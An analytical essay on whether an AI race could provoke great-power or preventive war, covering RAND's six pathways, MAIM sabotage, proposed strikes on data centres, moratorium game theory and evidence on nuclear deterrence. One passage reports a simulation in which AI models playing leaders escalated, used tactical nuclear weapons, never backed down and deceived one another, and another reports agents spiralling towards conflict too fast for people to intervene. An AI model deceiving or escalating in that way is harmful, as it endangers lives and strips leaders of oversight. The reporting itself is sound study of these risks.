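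Restraint can also be a mistake. Britain and France decided not to attack when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, and three years later they had to fight a much stronger Germany. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders doubted that even a successful attack would solve their security problems, and feared it would leave an unstable order that few people accepted as legitimate. Levy thinks this argument is important but needs more testing. He and Norrin Ripsman argue that British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary and so had a reason to wait.

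In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Soviet leaders, who showed no interest, about action against China's nuclear programme. In 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. Some American officials thought that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power. In Powell's model, a small shift in power gives a state little reason to attack.

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Soviet leaders may have been planning an attack, or they may have wanted to frighten China into negotiating. Border talks began in October. China's arsenal was tiny compared with the Soviet Union's, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying all of it in a first strike.

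## How advanced AI could shift power and tempt a state to attack

Nobody knows what AGI would do for the country that built it first, whereas governments that considered attacking a nuclear programme knew roughly what a bomb would do for their rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore look at the same AI programme and disagree about which of them it favoured. In Fearon's account of war, such disagreements can stop states from making a deal.

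### Six ways AI could lead to war

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research organisation, describe six ways AI might contribute to a war. They think none is likely to trigger a major war directly.

A state might attack because AI had made it stronger. For this to happen, its lead in AI must give it a military advantage. Its leaders must also want something they can't get by bargaining, and believe that the victim could not do them unbearable damage in return.

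A RAND report by Burdette, Mueller and five colleagues, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, gives some reason to doubt that the advantage would be so large. It expects large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons to become more effective relative to small numbers of excellent ones. AI will make enemy forces easier to find, but it will also help them hide and deceive. In the long run it could make military networks harder to attack. The report warns the United States not to assume that being first will give it an unassailable lead. If numbers matter more, the country with the most factories may gain more than the country with the best AI, and China currently has far more manufacturing than the United States.

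The state that is falling behind might instead start a preventive war. Its leaders would have to see the shift coming, believe an attack would stop it, and prefer war to the weaker position they would otherwise have to accept.

AI might also reduce an attacker's losses by replacing soldiers with machines. In Powell's model, a war that destroys 10% of the prize makes sense only if power is about to shift by more than about 11 percentage points. If AI cut the destruction to 5%, a shift of just over 5 points would be enough. But the enemy would have machines too, and could use them to attack people. Russia and Ukraine both use huge numbers of drones, and their war is still one of the bloodiest in decades.

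AI could also lead to war less directly, through social upheaval. If it put millions of people out of work, a government might start a conflict abroad to distract them. The government would have to expect the public to rally behind it, and it would need a loyal army that it could spare from keeping order at home. A leader who only wants a foreign enemy to blame could instead use tariffs and angry speeches, which would do much less harm to the country than a war with a great power. AI might also reduce discontent, since Rendall and colleagues note that rapid economic growth could ease tensions.

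An accident could start a war even if no state had a motive to attack. For example, an AI system might fire on a ship it had misidentified. To cause a war, the system would need control of real weapons, and the other side would have to take the mistake for a deliberate attack or respond before anyone could explain. When an American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban Missile Crisis, neither government treated it as the start of a war. This fits RAND's view that leaders in a crisis usually try to manage it.

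Leaders can also keep AI out of the most dangerous decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon". Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear state would keep humans in control. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think a weaker state that was falling behind might find automation attractive.

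Finally, AI could give leaders bad advice. Georgia Cole of Chatham House, a British research institute, imagines a system that mistakes harmless signs for a nuclear attack and leads a president to retaliate, according to Digi24's *„Cine câștigă în domeniul IA, câștigă totul*. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing systems are dangerous enough. In a crisis, these systems could amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. This would cause a war only if the leaders trusted the system and nobody around them had both better information and the courage to object. Good AI advice could also correct human mistakes, so AI might raise or lower the overall risk of war.

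RAND's researchers rely on existing restraints: leaders' caution, nuclear deterrence, international institutions and human oversight. These are good reasons to think that any one of the six is improbable. But AI could weaken some of these restraints, for instance by leaving less time for human oversight. Several of the six could also operate at once. For example, a government facing unrest at home might also receive bad advice about a rival's AI programme.

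Even small risks add up. Suppose the annual chance of a great-power war without AI is 1.5%, and each of the six risks adds 0.1 percentage points. The annual chance rises to 2.1%, and the chance of war within ten years rises from about 14% to 19%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how RAND's researchers could be right that AI probably won't cause a major war, even if it makes one noticeably more likely.

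### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In a February 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play national leaders against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Digi24 reports that the models chose options involving nuclear signalling in 95% of the crises. New Scientist instead reports that a model used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, which is a much more serious step than signalling.

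Payne found that all-out nuclear attack was rare. But threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing. The models also tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what the opponent believed.

Payne's simulation is useful evidence about how the models reason, and a government that plans to consult one in a crisis should take it seriously. It's much weaker evidence about how states behave. Nobody dies in a simulation, and no leader has to face voters or generals afterwards. Payne also decided which moves were available and what counted as winning. With three models and 21 games, the results may depend heavily on a few tendencies of those particular models, which developers have since replaced with newer ones.

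Real governments have behaved very differently from the models. In several crises, the United States and the Soviet Union sent each other nuclear signals but never used a nuclear weapon. If leaders in real crises behaved as the models did, nuclear weapons would almost certainly have been used again since 1945. The simulations would become relevant to states' behaviour if leaders began handing decisions to models or following their advice without much question.

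Leaders might not feel, at the time, that they are choosing to hand decisions over to AI. *AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents traded dozens of moves a day as they probed for an advantage. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could spiral towards conflict. When moves come that quickly, people might have little opportunity to intervene.

### When an attack on an AI programme would make sense

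In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios of AGI development. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

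A simplified calculation helps to explain why this might be so. Let g be the chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage if left alone, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, and L the harm of losing. Let e be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N the harm of that war. Leaving out smaller costs, an attack makes sense only if

g × s × L > e × N.

A state without AGI may fear that its rival will get it first. Its leaders might put g at 0.2, because they doubt the technology will do what its promoters claim, and s at 0.3, because the rival can rebuild. If they set L at 1, N at 2 and e at 0.25, attacking would prevent an expected loss of 0.06 but create one of 0.5. The attack would make sense only if e, the chance of nuclear war, were below 3%.

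A state that already has AGI might want to keep its rival from catching up. Having seen what AGI can do, its leaders might put g at 0.8. Its AI might help it find and disable the rival's programme, which could raise s to 0.6. The expected loss from waiting would then be 0.48, almost as large as the expected loss from nuclear war. If the state's AI also reduced the chance of nuclear war to 0.15, the attack would look worthwhile.

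All these numbers are invented, and the second case depends on whether AGI helps the attacker. But the difference between the cases doesn't depend on the exact values. A state with AGI can see what it stands to lose, so it doesn't have to risk a war over a forecast as a state without AGI would. The state with a monopoly on AGI is also the declining state described in the previous section, because its advantage will shrink as soon as its rival catches up.

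The closest historical case is encouraging, since the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. But it had few bombs and good reason to fear the Soviet army. A state with a monopoly on AGI might face fewer such obstacles, or much greater ones because its rival has nuclear weapons.

### The case for greater danger

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be much more dangerous than its supporters admit. They call it the "Manhattan trap", after the American project that built the atomic bomb. People who want their country to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the winner military dominance. Without that assumption, there is much less reason to race. But if rivals share it, they have a strong reason to attack the leading country before it finishes, which makes the race likely to end in war.

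In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to build a healthy lead in AI, use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime. That is a large assumption, because his plan would leave China at the mercy of American superintelligence.

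But the trap arises only if leaders on both sides believe in superintelligence, and many may not. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction for now, which makes preventive war less likely. They also doubt that China is racing towards it, at least judging by its public actions. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

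They are more worried about what would happen if the activity stopped looking harmless. AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then speed up the next round of improvement. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Leaders who saw one under way in a rival country might risk nuclear war to avoid being dominated, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States ran such a risk over Cuba in 1962. Convincing evidence would also come late, so a government that waited for it might have only weeks to act, with no time to look for allies or speed up its own programme.

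*AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's explanations for war to a period of very fast AI progress. It argues that people may not understand the strategic importance of the latest technology, let alone of what will arrive within the next year. With no similar situations to learn from, they could make terrible mistakes while acting in ways that seemed reasonable. Fearon's two main explanations assume rational leaders, so this confusion would add to the danger those explanations describe.

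Competition over AI might also lead to a war over Taiwan, whose chips the United States and China both need to train and run AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Chinese leaders who thought American AI would soon make an invasion of Taiwan impossible would have a reason to invade early, even if they had no interest in attacking the American AI programme. This seems a more plausible path to a great-power war than a missile strike on California, because the two countries already have a serious dispute over Taiwan and are preparing for a war over it.

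These arguments make a good case that a race would raise the risk of war, but they don't show how likely war is. Burdette and Demelash could accept most of them and still call war improbable. The disagreement is over how many leaders will come to believe that AGI brings dominance, and how soon. If most never do, the motive for a preventive attack stays weak, whatever AGI can actually achieve.

### Whether the lead would be large enough

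A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Aschenbrenner and others think superintelligence could provide one. For instance, it might design new weapons or cripple a rival's defences, though this wouldn't necessarily be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

Leads in AI have been short so far. At the start of 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Such estimates rely mostly on released models, so an American company could be further ahead with an unreleased one. They also don't account for how many copies of a model each country can run, where the United States has an advantage because it has more advanced chips.

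How much a seven-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if it keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress, which is longer than America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted.

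Many AI researchers take this kind of acceleration seriously. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and Rendall and colleagues report that more than half gave it at least an even chance. Specifically, they thought that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks. But the survey's middle estimate gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that level only by 2047. (More recent estimates tend to be earlier.)

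New designs also take time to become weapons. A model could design a better submarine detector in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them, put them in the sea and train people to use them. Fearon and other sceptics think procurement and production will hold back even brilliant inventions. If factories took three years to deliver the detectors, a rival seven months behind would have plenty of time to respond. Superintelligence might speed up production too, but probably not as much as design. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

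Rivals can also steal AI models. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copies them gets much of the benefit of the research without paying for it. Some analysts therefore think espionage would make any advantage temporary. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale, so theft would help a rival catch up in knowledge faster than in industrial strength.

These points make it unlikely that an ordinary lead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. Such an advantage remains possible if an intelligence explosion is very fast and the leading state can keep its models secret and act before its rivals respond. The first premise of the argument for war is that AI will quickly shift power between great powers. That premise is therefore much less secure than people who talk about "winning" AI tend to assume.

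However, leaders may overestimate the lead and act on that belief. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes opposing views on whether the greatest danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that faster development could make the situation clearer and so more stable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks unrestrained competition risks disaster.

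Fearon's theory partly supports both views. Better information would help two states that disagree about who would win a war. But it would reassure a state that fears falling behind only if it showed that the shift in power was small. If the state correctly saw that it was about to fall far behind, better information would not help and might even persuade it to attack.

### Threatening sabotage instead of war

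Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang think the great powers can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to striking data centres. Each state knows the others can do this, so none makes the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

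MAIM is attractive because it offers an option short of war. In the calculation above, a state without AGI would not risk a 25% chance of nuclear war to stop its rival. But if a cyberattack had the same 30% chance of success and only a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.06 while adding an expected loss of 0.02. Sabotage may therefore be far more likely than a preventive war, and leaders who start with it may believe they are avoiding war.

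Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about research that looks much like ordinary commercial work. Governments would also need to agree on how much progress counts as a bid for dominance, and there is no obvious threshold.

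Sabotage might also fail. A company can keep copies of a model in several places and restart a training run from a saved version, so a cyberattack may delay it by only a few weeks. If Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are right in their criticism of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a state has to choose between accepting its rival's progress and attacking more violently. The threat of sabotage also encourages both sides to hide their programmes or move them underground, which would make it harder for each to see what the other was doing. As Debs and Monteiro argue, states are more likely to attack on suspicion when a rival could be arming in secret.

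David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has looked for changes that would make MAIM meet the conditions for deterrence. MAIM may well be useful as a warning to governments that their rivals won't remain passive. But it would keep the peace only if both sides interpreted secret evidence correctly and the victim of each attack chose not to retaliate.

#### Stokes's advice and the strikes on Gulf data centres

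In 2026 the more violent options entered the American policy debate. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the report *Superpowers and AGI*. He considers what the United States should do if China seems about to develop AGI first. One option is to sabotage the Chinese systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The "final option" is to destroy data centres with missiles and bombs.

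TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* makes this sound like a recommendation to attack, but in the passages it quotes, Stokes is more cautious and calls bombing the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he wants American agencies to examine such scenarios and work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. Planning an attack is very different from ordering one, but a government with a plan ready can act on it sooner, and its rival has to take the plan into account.

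The Chinese reaction shows how that can happen. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of such attacks "indistinguishable from terrorism" and suggests that Stokes's ideas could become official policy. It also objects to a "preemptive strike", though an attack to stop China from developing AGI would be preventive in the sense used here, because no Chinese attack would be imminent. The editorial suggests that China's leaders would have trouble treating the bombing of a data centre as a limited move, though it does not reveal what they would do.

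States can bomb data centres. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit data centres in the Gulf belonging to the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services. TechRadar reports that the attack knocked some American military capabilities offline, and treats this as evidence that strikes can neutralise AI systems.

The strikes show that data centres are large, fixed and hard to protect, and that a state at war may regard a commercial one as a target. They are much weaker evidence about attacks meant to stop an AGI programme. Iran was already at war, so the strikes did not start a conflict, and it was not trying to stop anyone from building more powerful AI. Destroying a few buildings in the Gulf also left the American AI companies' main computers and researchers untouched. An attack on a national programme would have to hit far more sites inside a nuclear-armed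 country, and surviving researchers could start again.

### Making restraint believable

A state that is ahead in AI could reduce its rival's fear by promising not to exploit its lead. The promise is hard to believe because, as in any commitment problem, nobody can enforce it later. Proposals to address this try to make the promise more credible or make it matter less.

Fearon found that a rising state can benefit from giving up some future strength now. The United States has eased its export controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to race. But the sales also make money for an American company, and the US government can stop them at any time, so Chinese leaders have little reason to see them as a lasting commitment.

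A state gives up less by sharing safety research. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It shared this because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for controlling AI. This would reduce the risk of an accident and show some goodwill, but it would not stop either side from using a safe superintelligence against the other.

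Hardware could provide stronger guarantees. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so the biggest data centres are hard to hide. Researchers have proposed chips that report their location or refuse to take part in a training run above an agreed size. Inspectors could then check the machines without trusting the government that owns them, though the machines would have to resist tampering by that government's best engineers. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Control over chips may therefore delay the problem for years without solving it permanently.

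#### When a moratorium would be in each state's interest

Verification matters because it can make a moratorium worth keeping for purely selfish reasons. Suppose two equal states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each keeps half of everything at stake, worth 0.5. If only one races, it wins everything, worth 1, unless it loses control of its AI, in which case both states get nothing. Let r be the chance of losing control. Racing alone is then worth 1 − r, so a selfish state holds back only if

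0.5 ≥ 1 − r, or r ≥ 0.5.

If the chance of losing control, r, is below 50%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each expects (1 − r)/2, less than the 0.5 each would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 50%, each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is closer to the second case, which they call a trust dilemma.

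Few governments would believe that the risk is as high as 50%, but inspections can make up the difference. Suppose inspectors have a chance v of catching a state that cheats in time to stop it, and that the punishment leaves it with 0.4. Holding back is now better if

0.5 ≥ 0.4v + (1 − v)(1 − r).

Inspectors have to catch at least 80% of attempts to cheat if r is 10%, but only about 67% if r is 30%. So the more seriously governments take the risk of losing control, the less reliable the inspections need to be.

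Doubts about whether the winner would dominate also encourage restraint. If a successful racer would win only 70% of what is at stake, a selfish state would hold back without any inspections once r reached about 29%. This is another reason why winner-takes-all claims are dangerous, even when people make them only to get their own government's attention.

The example leaves out a lot. More than two countries might race, companies have their own interests, and a leader may care more about the next election than about the long-term future. It also omits how the two states would get from a race to a moratorium. The leading state may refuse to stop, and the trailing state may want to catch up first.

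A state can also prepare to live with a rival's lead. It can protect its nuclear forces and communications, spread out its data centres and keep enough AI research of its own to catch up. A state has less to gain from a desperate attack if it is more likely to survive as an independent power. It can make these preparations without an agreement with the rival, although the rival may mistake some of them for a plan to attack.

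#### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have made some progress in talks. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November.

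The incident channel could help most with accidents, because it lets each side explain quickly that it did not order an attack. It will be less useful against a preventive war, which the attacker starts deliberately. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country can build. They could lead to limits later, since governments have to agree on what they fear before they can agree on what to inspect. The two sides have not quite agreed on their fears yet. China's statement on the summit calls the talks simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

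## Whether nuclear deterrence still prevents great-power war

In Powell's model, no shift of power can justify a preventive attack if the war would destroy half or more of what the two states are fighting over. A full nuclear war between great powers would almost certainly destroy that much. Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, two American political scientists, therefore thought nuclear weapons had broken the link between shifts of power and war. If they were right, and AI does not change this, the argument for war fails at its third premise, however much stronger AI makes one state than another.

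### Why a nuclear war has no winner

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the greatest harm on the enemy's people. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. In Jervis's account, neither side could protect itself in an all-out war, so neither could win.

Nuclear deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter explained that a large arsenal is not enough, because one outdated bomb might destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground, and an attack could leave a state with nothing to retaliate with.

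In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he wrote that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if no state can be confident of disarming another. A rising state could then build more tanks, ships and even warheads than its rival without being able to conquer it.

In a 2025 essay commissioned by Perry World House and RAND, Fearon concludes that even if AGI made a country vastly richer, it could not use that wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power without a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able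 to make it give them up despite having thousands more warheads.

Nuclear states can still fight, however. Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The danger is greatest over places that matter greatly to both sides, such as Berlin during the Cold War or Taiwan today.

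### The case for a more peaceful change of leadership

*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the shift of power between the United States and China will be more peaceful than earlier ones. Its main reason is nuclear deterrence, but it also argues that today's conventional weapons favour the defender. European leaders before 1914 wrongly expected attackers to win quickly. Leaders today have less excuse for that mistake, because Russia failed to win in Ukraine within months.

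They also point out that many smaller states now avoid military alliances with either the United States or China. A war between the two might therefore draw in fewer countries than the war of 1914 did. They expect the two powers to compete for advantage through tariffs, sanctions and proxy wars.

The most recent precedent is the end of the Cold War, when power shifted sharply to the United States without a great-power war. The Soviet Union did not fight to stop its decline. This is encouraging, although the Soviet Union collapsed largely from within and no rising state overtook it. Its nuclear weapons also meant that nobody could take advantage of its weakness by invading, which removed one of a declining state's usual motives for preventive war.

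He and his colleagues allow for accidents and for a regional war involving both the United States and China, perhaps over Taiwan, but they doubt that such a war would grow into an all-out struggle for leadership. A war over Taiwan would still be a great-power war, so their optimism is mainly about avoiding world war. They make another exception for a great power that alone had a foolproof means of attack, but they think this is unlikely soon because technology spreads so fast.

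### What the statistics show

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states year by year to test the effect of nuclear weapons. War and smaller military disputes were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was far less likely but small disputes were more common.

Rauchhaus's results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, according to *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, a reply by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller. They reproduced his results from his data and code, and traced this implausibly large estimate to a computational error. With methods they considered more suitable, pairs of nuclear states were neither significantly less likely to fight wars nor significantly more prone to small clashes.

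Bell and Miller (2013) suggest other reasons why nuclear states rarely fight each other. Most are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. They also accept that nuclear weapons may deter particular kinds of war, such as the wars of conquest Fearon has in mind.

A result that is "not significant" is weak evidence that nuclear weapons have no effect, because the record is too short to estimate the risk of war precisely. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) lists 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, for a combined 1,115 years. If the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan is the only war among them, the annual chance of war for such a pair could be anywhere from 1 in 44,000 to 1 in 200 (a 95% interval that treats the years as independent).

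A fair comparison is also hard to find. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, pairs of nuclear states average 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01. This 25-fold difference is not a fair measure of the weapons' effect, because states with dangerous enemies are more likely to want nuclear weapons, while most non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight each other. Rauchhaus's analysis also gave Britain and France, which are allies, the same weight as the United States and the Soviet Union.

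Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve this by comparing each pair of states with an artificial one. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs so that the mixture closely matched the two countries' record before both had nuclear weapons. After 1990, when they count Pakistan as a nuclear state, the two countries had more conflict than the mixture predicted. They found no such increase for China and India after 1988 or for the United States and North Korea after 2006.

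*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that such studies have mixed results because they neglect indirect conflicts. If nuclear states fight through other countries' armies and militias, a study of direct clashes will miss much of the violence. Such wars can kill huge numbers of people without ending the peace between the great powers.

### Smaller wars between nuclear states

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, described the "stability-instability paradox" in the 1960s. When neither side expects the other to start an all-out nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight smaller wars.

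Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" version, leaders believe that a small war will stay small, so they start one without much fear. In the "brinkmanship" version, they know it might escalate and use that danger to force concessions. A limited war over Taiwan would be fairly safe if the red-line version were right, but extremely dangerous if leaders were deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war. Johnson favours the brinkmanship version and illustrates it with fictional scenarios of an AI-enabled war over Taiwan. The scenarios help in thinking about how escalation might happen but, being fictional, they aren't evidence of how likely it is.

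The Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 fit the paradox, but nuclear weapons may not explain them. Although the Soviet arsenal was much larger, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, and the fighting killed far fewer people than a war would have. According to Bailo and Goldsmith, conflict between the two countries was low while only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and rose after China acquired them in 1964. But by then the two governments had also quarrelled bitterly over ideology and the leadership of the communist world, and conflict later subsided although both kept their nuclear weapons.

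Kargil is the stronger case. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove most of them out with artillery, infantry and air strikes, but its government ordered the armed forces not to cross the line. More than 1,000 people died.

Powell's 2015 model of nuclear crises explains how Pakistan might have expected to gain from attacking India. Using more force improves a state's chances in a limited war but also increases the risk of nuclear war. India had much stronger conventional forces, but fear of escalation discouraged it from using them fully. A weaker state that cared more about Kashmir could therefore attempt an attack that India's full strength might otherwise have deterred.

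Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons held India back in the Kargil war. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, finds deterrence the most convincing explanation. Sumit Ganguly agrees, because public anger and an approaching election gave the Indian government good reasons to hit harder. But India's army chief at the time said political leaders had avoided crossing the Line of Control mainly to win international support. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question.

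India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, this time with missiles, drones and air strikes well beyond Kashmir, before agreeing to a ceasefire after four days. They stopped well short of full-scale war, but the episode shows how much fighting two nuclear states may be willing to risk.

### Near misses: robustness or luck

The nuclear peace looks less secure when we consider the few days on which it almost ended. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, on the day an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, wanted to fire it, and a senior officer named Vasily Arkhipov talked him out of it.

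Jervis gives a more reassuring view of the Cuban missile crisis. He writes that the more historians have learned about it, the more it looks like a compromise instead of an American victory. Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev withdrew his from Cuba. Both leaders feared nuclear war and made concessions to avoid it, as deterrence theory predicts, but they were not the ones making decisions aboard the submarine.

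In September 1983, three weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and because ground radar had detected nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. That November, a NATO exercise that simulated the release of nuclear weapons led the Soviet Union to put some of its aircraft on higher alert. An American intelligence review later concluded that the danger had been serious, but some historians find little evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

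Optimists say both years show a robust system. Petrov was one part of it, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation before ordering a launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan took the opposite view in his 1993 book The Limits of Safety. He found so many accidents and false alarms in America's nuclear forces that he thought luck had played a considerable part in avoiding nuclear war.

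Surviving past crises is limited evidence for the optimists. Suppose the world has come through five crises of this kind. If each had a one in three chance of ending in war, the low end of the range Kennedy reportedly gave for Cuba, the chance of avoiding war in all five was about 13%. If each had a one in twenty chance, it was about 77%. Peace was therefore about six times as likely under the lower risk. But even at one in twenty, five more such crises would carry a 23% chance of war.

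### Other explanations of the long peace

Nuclear deterrence may not deserve all the credit for the peace since 1945. The table compares it with other common explanations.

| Explanation | What it explains well | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | Caution between the United States and the Soviet Union | Allies stay at peace without needing to deter each other |
| Trade | The cost of a war between the United States and China | The United States and the Soviet Union traded little |
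| Democracy | Peace in western Europe, and between Japan and the United States | The Soviet Union was not a democracy, and China is not one |
| Norms and memories of the world wars | Reluctance to start another world war | Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second |
| American dominance | Peace among America's allies, and the absence of an equal rival in the 1990s | The Soviet Union was a serious military rival during the Cold War |

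The best-known argument that norms prevent great-power war comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who argued that the Second World War was terrible enough to deter the great powers from another one even without nuclear weapons. Fresh memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, but Mueller replies that hardly any European leader except Hitler wanted another war. Even if he is right, a peace that one leader can end is not very secure. The norm against taking territory by force has also weakened. As He and colleagues note, the great majority of states still refuse to recognise Russia's conquests in Ukraine, but the norm did not prevent the invasion.

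Conventional military strength probably also helped prevent war. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional attack. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had trusted nuclear weapons alone to keep the peace.

Nuclear deterrence and memories of war are the only explanations in the table that fit the whole American–Soviet rivalry, and the leaders' behaviour in 1962 suggests that nuclear weapons frightened them. Deterrence therefore seems to deserve much of the credit, though not all of it. If AI undermined deterrence, some other restraints would remain. But one of them, American dominance, is shrinking, and He and colleagues warn that trade and technology disputes between the United States and China have weakened another.

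### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

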